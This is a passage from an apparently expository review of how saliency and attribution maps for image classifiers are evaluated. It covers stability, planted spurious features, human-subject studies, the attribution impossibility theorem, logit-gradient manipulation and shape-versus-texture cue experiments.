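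| Map | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | not applicable | 0.09 |
| RISE | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 1.94 |
| Input gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.19 | 17.18 |

Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients differently, is the most stable method in the table on the convolutional network and by far the least stable on the transformer. A few extreme pictures inflate the transformer average, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a map tested on one design will behave well on another.

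A saliency map can be stable simply because it is uninformative, as a uniformly grey map would be. Attention rollout and RISE, the two most stable methods on ViT-B/16, also had the most evenly spread attributions. A stability check is therefore useful only for maps that have already passed a removal test. To run it, an experimenter can add faint noise to a rendering, confirm that the margin has hardly changed, and see whether the same parts of the car stay bright.

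### Planting a known spurious feature

A saliency map can also be tested on a case where the right answer is known, which none of these checks does. An experimenter can train a classifier to depend on a spurious feature, one that affects the classification but is not part of what makes the object what it is, and then check whether the map highlights that feature.

In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added artefacts such as a text tag, a stripe or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class and confirmed that the resulting networks relied on them. Outside the laboratory, a user usually doesn't know what the artefact is. Under that condition, the explanations they tested were ineffective, especially for the blurred background. Attribution maps also suggested that a network depended on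 an artefact when it did not.

The blur would be hard to detect even with a perfectly faithful map, because the map could only highlight the background. A user would have to guess whether the network was responding to the grass, its colour or its blur.

The sunglasses experiment from 2026 is an easier case because the white circle was small, visible and in one place. Maps computed with the altered network moved towards the circle. But the researchers knew where to look, so the result shows that a map can confirm a suspected shortcut, which is easier than revealing one that nobody suspected.

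Someone studying cars could add a red dot to every car in a training set and train a network on it. They should then add the dot to pictures of trucks and check that the car logit rises, because the network may not learn to use the dot if ordinary features are enough to identify cars. Someone who hasn't been told about the dot should then look at the saliency maps and write down what the classifier uses. The same person should also see maps from a network trained without the dot, to measure false alarms.

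### Whether maps help people

Faithful maps may still be of little use to their readers. Three controlled studies from 2021 and 2022 tested this by measuring what participants could do with a map.

In *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen asked 320 lay people and 11 experts to judge whether a classifier's label for a picture was right. Saliency maps helped them no more than similar pictures from the training set did. On a harder task with dog breeds, people who worked with the classifier and saw the maps made worse decisions than the classifier alone. Automatic scores for the maps poorly predicted how much the maps helped people.

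*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) used nearly 1,000 participants to test Grad-CAM and three kinds of network designed to be interpretable. In one task, people saw a prediction with its explanation and judged how likely the prediction was to be correct. In another, they saw explanations for four candidate classes and picked the one they thought was right. The explanations led people to trust even wrong predictions, and were not distinct enough for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

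The results of Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) are more favourable. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, 1,150 participants studied a classifier's decisions, some with maps and some without, and then predicted its answers for new pictures. Some kinds of map helped them discover that a classifier was using the background and learn an unfamiliar strategy for identifying leaves. None helped them predict the classifier's errors on ImageNet, which of the three tasks is the closest to explaining why a classifier misses a particular car.

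These studies mostly used convolutional networks and older maps, so their results provide little evidence about how well a map from a newer method such as AttnLRP would do. Neither *Does Explainability Transfer?* nor the breast MRI study measured human performance, so it is unclear whether higher faithfulness scores on transformers lead to better decisions. People still probably tend to trust a plausible picture, since newer networks give no reason to expect that to have changed. Poolpol and colleagues mention earlier work in which radiologists considered attention maps useful, but that doesn't show that the radiologists made fewer mistakes with them.

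### Why a map on the object is not enough

Many papers evaluate maps by checking whether they fall on the object. This is easy, since datasets already come with boxes or outlines, and it matches what people expect to see. But scores based on boxes can overstate how closely a map follows the object. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Grad-CAM's peak was inside the object's box in 100% of pictures for Swin-B, a transformer whose attention works within local windows. A random point would have been inside 61% of the time, because the boxes are large and usually central. Only 51% of the map's total attribution was inside the object's exact outline, and no combination of method and network exceeded 60%.

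Even an exact outline shows only where the object is, so a map scores poorly against it for correctly showing that the classifier uses the road. A map that hardly depends on the classifier can also score well, as LayerCAM's success at finding tumours shows.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues may also have found a case where a faithful map scores poorly against the tumour's outline. Gliomas and meningiomas, two types of brain tumour, covered about the same number of grid cells, so their maps should have been about equally precise. Yet the typical meningioma map was 4.2 times as concentrated on the tumour as chance would predict, while the typical glioma map was only 1.7 times as concentrated. Meningiomas have sharp borders, while gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling there. The classifier may have been using that swelling, which lies outside the outline. The researchers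 suggest this explanation but did not test it by hiding the swelling.

Even a faithful saliency map that highlights the right object can fail to reveal a spurious feature. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, checked their Grad-CAM maps with deletion, insertion and weight randomisation, and concluded that their classifier relies on the signing hand. The classifier was right for 96.4% of test pictures when the same people could appear in training and testing, but for 85.2% when the test pictures came from six people who were not in the training data. It had apparently learned some features specific to individual signers. Those features may well be on the hand too, where a map cannot distinguish them from finger position.

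*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that larger networks do not consistently score better on localisation-based measures of explanation quality. Even a consistent improvement would have been ambiguous, since it could mean that larger networks use the background less or just that their saliency maps are tidier.

With a 3D model, the experimenter can test directly whether the classifier uses the background. If the map for a rendered car highlights the road, the experimenter can replace the road with other surfaces, keeping the car, camera and light fixed, and measure the margin each time. If the margin consistently falls, the classifier was using the road and the map correctly highlighted it.

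## What attribution scores cannot establish

Even if a saliency map has passed all of these checks and gives a car's headlight the highest attribution, a designer can't conclude from the map that a brighter headlight would make the car more recognisable. Two classifiers can give the headlight the same attribution even though brightening it raises the car's score in one and lowers it in the other.

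### Two functions with the same attribution

Let $t$ be the brightness of the headlight, with $t = 0$ as the baseline (switched off) and $t = 1$ as its value in the picture. Take two classifiers whose scores for "car" depend on $t$ as follows:

$$f(t) = t, \qquad g(t) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 0.5).$$

| Brightness $t$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score $f(t)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
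| Score $g(t)$ | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.9 |

The scores $f$ and $g$ both rise by 1 between the baseline and the picture, so Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give the headlight an attribution of 1 for either classifier. Occlusion does too, because switching the headlight off lowers either score by 1. But at $t = 1$ the slope of $f$ is 1 and the slope of $g$ is −1, so the designer should dim the headlight slightly to raise $g$, although the same change would lower $f$.

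A low attribution does not establish that the score is insensitive to a feature either. The function $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 0.5)$ is 0 at both $t = 0$ and $t = 1$, so the headlight gets an attribution of 0, but at $t = 1$ the score is falling twice as steeply as $g$.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that this problem affects every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, as described earlier for Integrated Gradients.

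The argument relies on linearity only for classifiers that add up a separate function of each feature, $F(x) = \sum_j F_j(x_j)$. For such a classifier, the method must give feature $j$ the attribution it would get if $F_j$ were the whole classifier. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on Shapley values.

Together, the two properties leave no choice about the attributions $\phi_j$ of an additive classifier:

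$$\phi_j = F_j(x_j) - F_j(x'_j).$$

If an additive classifier scores the headlight with a function $f$, replacing $f$ with a function $g$ that matches it at the two endpoints leaves every attribution in the picture unchanged, even if $f$ and $g$ differ in between.

The theorem requires a class of models rich enough to contain such pairs, which behave differently near the picture but have offsetting differences further away. Linear classifiers are not rich enough, because if $F_j(x_j) = w_j x_j$, the attribution divided by the distance from the baseline gives $w_j$, which is the slope everywhere. Neural networks easily meet the condition, since $g$ can be built with only two ReLUs.

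The baseline must also lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. With a baseline of 0.9 instead of 0, the headlight's attribution score would be 0.1 for $f$ and −0.1 for $g$, and the sign would be correct for both.

Suppose a user sees only the attributions and must decide whether brightening the headlight raises or lowers the score. Let $p$ be the probability that the user answers "raises" on seeing this particular map. The answer is right with probability $p$ if the classifier is $f$ (the test's sensitivity) and with probability $1 - p$ if it is $g$ (its specificity). These add up to 1 whatever rule the user follows. The user is no better than random guessing in the exact sense that someone who ignores the map and answers "raises" with probability $p$ does equally well. More generally, for any test based on a complete and linear attribution, the worst-case sensitivity and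 the worst-case specificity add up to at most 1.

The result also applies to deciding whether a feature is spurious and to finding recourse, meaning a change to the input that would produce a different output.

The theorem limits what a user can infer from a complete and linear attribution method, such as Integrated Gradients. Some later papers misreport it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, and Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

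### Worst cases and small changes

The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in the class, and $g$ may be contrived. If a trained classifier behaves like $f$ for nearly every headlight, the designer's guess will usually be right. However, the designer cannot determine from the attributions whether it does, and needs other evidence. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result, though any average depends on how one weights the possible models.

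They also tested attribution methods on trained networks, using both tabular data and images, and drew ROC curves, which show how sensitivity and the false alarm rate change as the user moves the threshold for calling an attribution high. Random guessing gives a diagonal line. Complete and linear methods sometimes did little better than random guessing on these networks too, so the problem isn't confined to invented functions.

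The plain gradient is not complete, and the theorem does not apply to it for very small changes. At $t = 1$ it is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, which is correct for a slightly brighter headlight. How small the change has to be depends on the function's curvature. If the slope is $s$ at the starting point and changes by at most $L$ per unit, any step shorter than $2|s|/L$ moves the output in the direction the slope indicates. For the rippled function in the discussion of stability, $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, the slope at 0 is 11 and $L$ is 10,000, so the guarantee covers only steps shorter than 0.0022.

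Design changes are rarely that small. The gradient of $g$ correctly indicates that slight dimming helps. A brightness of 0.9 raises the score to 1.1, but a brightness of 0.2 lowers it to 0.6.

### Changing the logits without changing the probabilities

A different problem with using gradients to explain a logit is that the gradient can be changed to almost anything without changing the probabilities. As Srinivas and Fleuret point out, adding the same function $q$ of the picture to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor $e^{q}$ cancels in the softmax. But the gradient of the logit becomes $\nabla S_c + \nabla q$, and $q$ can be any function.

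Suppose a picture has only two features, the contrast of a wheel and the brightness of the sky, and the only classes are "car" and "truck". Let $q$ be −2 times the wheel plus 3 times the sky:

| Gradient | Wheel, before | Sky, before | Wheel, after | Sky, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car logit | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Truck logit | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Margin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The map for the car logit moves from the wheel to the sky, although the classifier makes exactly the same decisions. The margin's gradient doesn't change, because subtracting one logit from another removes $q$. More generally, if $r$ is the nearest rival,

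$$m_c = S_c - S_r = \ln\frac{p_c}{p_r},$$

so the probabilities completely determine the margin. Two classifiers that give the same probabilities for every picture therefore also have the same margins, the same margin gradients and the same Integrated Gradients for the margin. LRP can still differ between them because it depends on how the network computes the function.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) tests this on a convolutional network that recognises a soccer ball. After the same input-dependent term $q$ was added to every logit, Grad-CAM for the logit no longer located the ball, while Grad-CAM for the probability gave the same map as before. Methods that remove regions are also vulnerable if they record the logit, because hiding a region changes $q$ as well. For deletion tests, Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability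 or accuracy, though the margin between logits is just as safe.

Someone would add such a function to a classifier only deliberately, but ordinary training does not rule it out, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two training runs could produce networks with the same outputs for inputs near a given picture but very different logit gradients.

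In practice, logit maps often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because a logit also measures how typical a picture is of its class, and training happens to bring this measure close to the real distribution of photographs. They tested this with 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, by adding training terms that strengthened or weakened the match. They then replaced the pixels that each network's gradients marked as least important and measured accuracy. Accuracy held up better with the strengthened network's gradients than with the standard network's, and was worst with the weakened network's.

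The strengthened network's gradients were also a better guide to the standard network than the standard network's own gradients. So a map can score well on a removal test partly because it shows what pictures of the class look like, rather than which features this classifier uses to tell the class from other classes.

Using the margin solves the problem only when two classifiers assign exactly the same probabilities. If their margins differ by just the small ripple described earlier, the slopes of those margins can still differ by 10. Srinivas and Fleuret make the same point about the training loss.

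### Important regions that carry no information about the class

An attribution map can correctly show which regions a classifier uses, but this does not establish that each highlighted region is evidence for the class. Suppose a patch of car has a brightness of 5, of which 3 comes from the paint and 2 from the daylight, and a patch of sky has a brightness of 2, all from the daylight. A good classifier could subtract the sky's brightness from the car patch's to recover the paint's. With a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients then gives the car patch a score of 5 and the sky a score of −2. The sky gets this score even though it may look the same in photographs of cars and trucks, in which case it gives no information about the class on its own.

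Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists the gradient, LRP, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients among the methods that give these variables non-zero importance. The map correctly shows that the classifier uses the sky, but it does not establish that this sky looks different from the sky usually seen with cars, or that the classifier has learned a spurious link between sky and cars.

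### Rankings that change when the network is retrained

A researcher may want to explain more than one particular network and claim, for example, that classifiers trained on ImageNet rely more on headlights than on wheels. Caraker and colleagues prove a limit on such claims. They consider three properties of a ranking of features:

- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
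- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features. This has nothing to do with completeness in Integrated Gradients.

When features are correlated, no ranking of them can be complete, stable and faithful to the model. Suppose training can produce one model with a higher attribution for the headlight and another with a higher attribution for the wheel. A complete ranking has to put one feature first, say the headlight. If the ranking is also stable, it puts the headlight first for both models, so it is not faithful to the model with the higher attribution for the wheel.

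Training may produce models that rank the same two features in opposite orders, which researchers call the Rashomon property. Caraker and colleagues argue that this is inevitable if training is random and treats two correlated features symmetrically, because each feature is then equally likely to rank higher.

Most of the researchers' evidence comes from tabular data. In a dataset of 30 measurements of breast tumours, the largest perimeter and the largest area have a correlation of 0.98. Across 50 models built from decision trees, their order of importance flipped at a rate of 48%, when random ordering would give 50%. Across 20 small neural networks, the rate for this pair was 40%, and 380 of the 435 pairs of measurements had a rate above 10%. Because the approximate Shapley values are noisy, the researchers also recomputed them 20 times for a single network. Only 47 pairs then exceeded 10%,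 and the perimeter and area never changed places, so most of the instability came from retraining.

Correlation alone does not produce a high flip rate. One pair of measurements had a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2%, because one measurement was clearly more important than the other.

The experiment closest to image classification used 64-pixel pictures of the digits 0 and 1, and 572 of the 2,016 pairs of pixels were unstable. Its models were also decision trees, and the theorem applies only in part to deep image classifiers. It does not apply to a single fixed network, whose regions can be ranked faithfully and completely. It also assumes that a feature keeps its identity from one input to the next, but a pixel may show a wheel in one photograph and sky in another. Parts of a 3D model keep their identity, so the theorem fits a ranking of car parts across many renderings better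 than a ranking of pixels.

The symmetry argument is harder to apply to convolutional networks. A fully connected network can exchange two inputs by exchanging their weights, but a convolutional network cannot exchange two arbitrary pixels because its filters depend on which pixels are neighbours. Left and right headlights may be close to interchangeable, especially if the training pictures include mirror images, but headlights and wheels are not, so the only way to find out whether their ranking flips is to train several networks and compare the results.

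Some evidence suggests that maps do vary in this way. *Signal or noise?* examined networks that classify electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Networks trained on the same data with different random seeds all performed well, but the average correlation between their attribution maps was only 0.52. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) notes that earlier studies found the same effect for heatmaps of images.

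Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of many independently trained models and treating features as tied if they remain too close to separate. For the tumour perimeter and area, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate from 45% to 30%. The rate fell to zero with 50 models, but that means little because the researchers had trained only 50, so every average presumably used the same ones. The average also describes what the training procedure tends to produce, and may be wrong about the particular network that missed a car.

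### Querying the classifier directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For $f$ and $g$, one more evaluation is enough, because at a brightness of 1.1 one function's score is 1.1 and the other's is 0.9.

An experimenter might want to know whether making a real car's headlights 10% brighter raises the average margin across a defined set of scenes. They can render both versions in 200 scenes and subtract the margins scene by scene, which takes 400 forward passes. If the average gain is 0.10 and the gains have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.035. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.03 to 0.17, so the brighter headlights probably raise the average margin. This test needs no baseline, and the classifier's behaviour at other brightness levels doesn't affect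 the result, however strange it is.

Searching for the best change takes more evaluations. Suppose the brightness may vary between 1.0 and 1.5, and the average margin changes by at most 2 per unit of brightness. To guarantee a margin within 0.1 of the best possible, the experimenter needs to try a value within 0.05 of the best brightness. Five evenly spaced values (1.05, 1.15, 1.25, 1.35 and 1.45) are enough.

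Random values are less efficient. If the best brightness is well inside the range, 20% of the range is close enough to it, and 14 random tries have at least a 95% chance of finding such a value. If the best brightness is at the edge, only 10% of the range is close enough, and the same chance takes 29 tries. Bilodeau and colleagues' sampling formula does not account for peaks at the edge, so it can underestimate the number of tries needed. They support repeated querying with a theorem and a calculation with 20,000 evaluations, but did not test it in an experiment.

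The main weakness of querying is that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of properties. Five levels of each property make 625 combinations for four properties and almost 10 million for ten, so no one can search all 150,528 numbers in a picture this way.

Attributions can help an experimenter decide which parts to test first. Testing 30 car parts separately, at five brightness levels and in 200 scenes, takes 30,000 forward passes, while testing only the five parts with the highest attributions takes 5,000. The experimenter should also test a few parts with attributions near zero, since a part with zero attribution can still have a steep effect on the score.

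## Separating shape, texture and colour

A saliency map can correctly highlight the front wheel of a car without showing whether the classifier responds to the wheel's round outline, its pattern of spokes or the black of its tyre. Covering the wheel doesn't show this either, because it removes all three at once.

Researchers have used two designs to separate the effects of shape, texture and colour. One puts cues in conflict by combining the shape of one class with the texture of another in a single picture, and the experimenter records which class the network predicts. The other suppresses one kind of cue at a time in ordinary pictures. The two designs have led to opposite conclusions about ResNet-50.

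### Putting cues in conflict

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues ran the best-known conflict experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They had first tried removing texture by showing networks silhouettes and edge drawings, which the networks recognised much less well than people did. But the networks had learned from photographs, so the unfamiliar style could have caused the errors.

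They therefore made pictures by style transfer, which adjusts an image until its activations in a network's deeper layers match those of one photograph, while the correlations between its filter responses match those of another. The first photograph supplies the shape and the second the texture. The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on a white background, in 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. The textures came from 48 images, either close-ups of surfaces such as elephant skin or, for man-made objects, pictures of many copies side by side. All four networks in the study had classified every source image correctly.

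The result was 1,280 conflict images. ResNet-50 classified a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant, with a confidence of 64%.

If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, the shape-bias ratio is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

The ratio excludes answers that match neither shape nor texture, so a network that gives 20 shape answers, 60 texture answers and 20 others has a ratio of 25%. The ratio was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are strongly biased towards texture.

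They also showed that the bias depends on the training data. When they trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting, its ratio rose to 81%.

For several years this was the standard account of how convolutional networks recognise objects. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026), however, describes the ratio more narrowly, as a measure of which cue dominates when shape and texture disagree, not of how much ordinary recognition depends on each.

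A classifier can follow texture whenever it conflicts with shape, yet not need texture to recognise an object. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat 3 points for its fur and 2 for its outline, and the nearest rival class gets 1 point. If the cat has elephant skin instead, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2, so the classifier chooses "elephant". A classifier that always did this would have a shape-bias ratio of 0. But if the fur were smoothed away in the original photograph, "cat" would still win by 2 points to 1.

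### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues raise three objections to the conflict images and the way people responded to them:

- The texture source also carries colour and pieces of shape. In a picture that combines a boat with the texture of chairs, parts of chairs are still visible.
- Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture class takes up more of the picture than the shape class.
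- The people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons, which showed the outlines of the 16 categories. This may have nudged them towards shape.

In their own experiment, they suppressed features in four ways, using 50 photographs from each of 16 categories, mostly those that a ResNet-50 recognised with the highest confidence. To disturb global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles, which are about 75 pixels wide. A 6-by-6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up local shape, such as the contours of parts. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with neighbours of similar colour and so smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges. They removed colour by converting the photographs to grey.

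Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose from a list of written names or pressed an extra button if a picture was unclear. The table shows the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
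| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP with a vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

By this measure, the standard ResNet-50 depends mainly on local shape. The same architecture with a modern training recipe keeps more than twice as much accuracy without local shape, so convolutional networks don't inherently depend on it. But modern training doesn't always help, since EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 keep only 24% and 22% of their accuracy.

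The finding that local shape matters most is fairly robust. Counting an answer as correct whenever the right category had the highest probability, instead of requiring a probability above 0.5, raised the standard network's accuracy from 28% to 36% but didn't change the cues' order of importance. There are two reasons to be more cautious about the sizes of the losses.

The alterations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture and shape each one left, on scales where 1 is the original picture. The bilateral filter left 0.52 of the texture and 0.80 of the shape, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 0.18 of the shape. So the 80% figure "without texture" describes pictures that kept about half their measured texture, and a stronger filter would presumably have reduced the network's performance more.

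Shuffling also adds straight lines where unrelated tiles meet, which the texture measure cannot detect because it is capped at 1. Burgert and colleagues therefore tested the lines alone by drawing the borders of the shuffled tiles onto the intact picture. With an 8-by-8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 7% with shuffled tiles. Roughly half of the loss thus appeared without any shuffling, although the lines also interrupt real contours. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% with the lines alone and 35% with shuffled tiles. The standard network's 28% therefore probably overstates its dependence on local shape, and some of the advantage of newer networks is tolerance of artificial edges. Many of these newer networks trained on pictures with pasted or erased rectangles, which may have prepared them for this test.

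### Cleaner cues and separate scores

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) agree that the conflict images are flawed. Their benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, replaces them with better stimuli instead of suppressing cues in photographs.

They first examined whether style transfer separates the cues. If it does, classes whose shapes networks recognise well in conflict images should also be recognised well as silhouettes and edge drawings. Accuracy on the shape cue correlated mainly with accuracy on the edge drawings, not the silhouettes. Accuracy on the texture cue also correlated with accuracy on these pure shape tests, so some shape information had leaked into the texture cue. One cue also often dominated the image. In a picture of a keyboard with elephant skin, the keyboard is unrecognisable, so the answer "elephant" is little evidence that a network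 prefers texture to shape.

REFINED-BIAS presents each cue alone. Its shape images are white contours on black, and its texture images consist of rearranged patches from inside the object, away from its outline. There are 6,000 source photographs from 20 classes, ten with a distinctive shape, such as the hourglass, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as the strawberry. Both people and networks recognise these cues far more often than the old ones:

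| | Old shape cue | Old texture cue | New shape cue | New texture cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, correct answers | 78% | 42% | 99% | 87% |
| Convolutional networks, correct class ranked first | 4% | 21% | 46% | 63% |
| Agreement between people (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

Fleiss' kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. The comparison for networks somewhat favours the new images. A conflict image has two right answers, its shape and its texture, but a network can rank only one class first, so its shape and texture accuracies cannot add up to more than 100%. They add up to only 25%, so in about three quarters of cases the network's first choice was neither. Standard scoring does not show this because it considers only the benchmark's own categories.

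Kim and colleagues also criticise the shape-bias ratio itself. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has a ratio of 0.8, and so does one that recognises 80% and 20%, although the second is ten times better at both. The ratio can also rise because a network has become worse at texture. REFINED-BIAS therefore scores each cue separately. If the correct class has rank $r_i$ among all the classes for image $i$, the sensitivity to a cue is the average of $1/r_i$ over its $N$ images:

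$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}.$$

First place counts 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. The shape-bias ratio can be misleading. On the old images, it was 0.22 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.74 for one with strong adversarial training, which makes a network resist tiny malicious changes to its input. But the adversarially trained network was less sensitive to both shape (0.43, down from 0.56) and texture (0.50, down from 0.57).

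*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) supports this criticism with a different kind of test. It uses pairs of pictures generated from the same 16 square patches, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network gets a pair right only if it recognises both, which it can't do from the patches alone. Adversarial training and training on stylised images raised the shape-bias ratio but had little or no effect on how many pairs networks got right. Networks with similar ImageNet accuracy also differed widely on this test. A vision transformer trained on labelled photographs got 24% of the pairs right, and one of the same size from SigLIP, which learns from captioned images, got 78%.

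### What counts as texture

The two critical papers agree that texture does not dominate a standard ResNet-50. Burgert and colleagues find that removing texture lowers its accuracy much less than removing local shape does. On REFINED-BIAS, the network is almost equally sensitive to shape and texture, so its texture preference is about 0.5, compared with 0.78 on the old conflict images.

Tests that suppress a cue and tests that show it alone differ on how much texture matters. This is partly because suppression measures what a network needs when the other cues are still there, while showing a cue alone measures whether the network can use it at all. For example, a network may be able to recognise a strawberry from a patch of its skin, but still recognise the whole fruit when the skin's texture is suppressed.

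The definitions of texture differ as well. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same everywhere, so a picture of many bottles side by side is a bottle texture. Under Burgert and colleagues' definition, the contour of each bottle is local shape. If a network recognises the picture by these contours, that is evidence for texture in the 2018 experiment but for shape under the 2025 definition, so part of the reversal comes from the change in definition.

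Kim and colleagues define texture as a pattern that repeats consistently in patches of different sizes, and shape as geometric structure that does not repeat. A zebra's stripes are texture by this definition. Burgert and colleagues test for dependence on texture with a bilateral filter, which keeps strong edges and so leaves the stripes largely intact. They test for dependence on shape by shuffling tiles of the image, which leaves the stripes visible within each tile. A network that recognised zebras purely by their stripes would therefore do well on both tests and appear to depend on neither texture nor shape. Zebras, corn and stone walls are among the classes for which Burgert and colleagues' ResNet-50 depended least on local shape. Their texture figures are best read as covering only fine surface detail.

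REFINED-BIAS does not treat colour as a separate cue, so a patch of strawberry may score as texture partly because it is red. It also leaves out classes without a distinctive cue. Kim and colleagues give cars and boats as examples, because their metal surfaces are uninformative. When they ran the test on ambiguous classes, it no longer detected the effects of training methods designed to strengthen a model's use of shape. Scores on distinctive classes such as hourglasses and strawberries are therefore weak evidence about how a model recognises cars.

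Kim and colleagues object that the suppression test does not fully account for low-level texture and relies on ratios. The first objection is fair, as the zebra shows. The second is weaker, because retained accuracy compares a network's accuracy before and after the alteration, not its use of shape and texture. Kim and colleagues also compared the benchmarks on ResNet-50s trained in different ways. REFINED-BIAS showed more shape preference after every kind of training meant to encourage it, while the suppression test indicated a shift towards texture after training with shape augmentation. This counts against the suppression test only if such training has its intended effect, which a benchmark is supposed to test.

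For someone interested in a single object, the variation between classes matters more than this dispute. When Burgert and colleagues tested a standard ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, each class kept on average 62% of its accuracy with texture suppressed and 24% with local shape suppressed. Suppressing texture reduced accuracy more than it did with 16 broad categories, presumably because fine detail helps more in telling dog breeds apart than in telling a dog from a truck. In 12% of the classes, local shape mattered no more than texture. The model relied unusually heavily on texture for classes such as the stingray and the bath towel, and heavily on colour for classes such as sunglasses and the coffeepot.

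### Naming the part or concept

Shape, texture and colour are broad categories, and a user may want a more specific answer, such as "spokes". Some methods analyse the network's activations to look for one.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) starts with many crops from photographs that the network assigns to one class. It collects the activations for these crops in a matrix $A$ and approximates it as $A \approx UW^{\mathsf T}$, where no entry of $U$ or $W$ is negative. Each column of $W$ is a recurring pattern of activations, called a concept, and $U$ records how strongly each crop contains it. To measure the concepts' importance, the method randomly weakens them and calculates how much of the variation in the network's output is due to each. It then draws a saliency map for each concept.

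In one example, a ResNet-50 classified an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were ones the researchers named "dirt" and "ski pants", which people often wear when they shovel snow. These concepts are much more informative than a single map, but their names come from people looking at the crops. The network may have responded to the colour of the dirt or to its grain.

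CRAFT also helped users in two of the three tasks that Colin and colleagues designed. When a network told huskies from wolves, people who saw CRAFT's concepts predicted the network's answers 1.53 times as accurately as people without explanations, compared with 1.34 times for Grad-CAM. On the task about the network's errors with two kinds of fox, CRAFT's ratio was 0.87, so it did not help.

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) describes TEXTER, a method that automatically finds phrases to describe the features a classifier uses. TEXTER uses Integrated Gradients to find the six internal units that contribute most to a class, generates an image that activates them strongly, and uses CLIP to find the phrases that best match that image. For a photograph of a cat, an earlier method that described the whole picture returned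 "cushions", while TEXTER returned "whisker spots". TEXTER can only choose from a prepared list, typically of 130 phrases, and a phrase may fit the generated image without describing what the classifier used.

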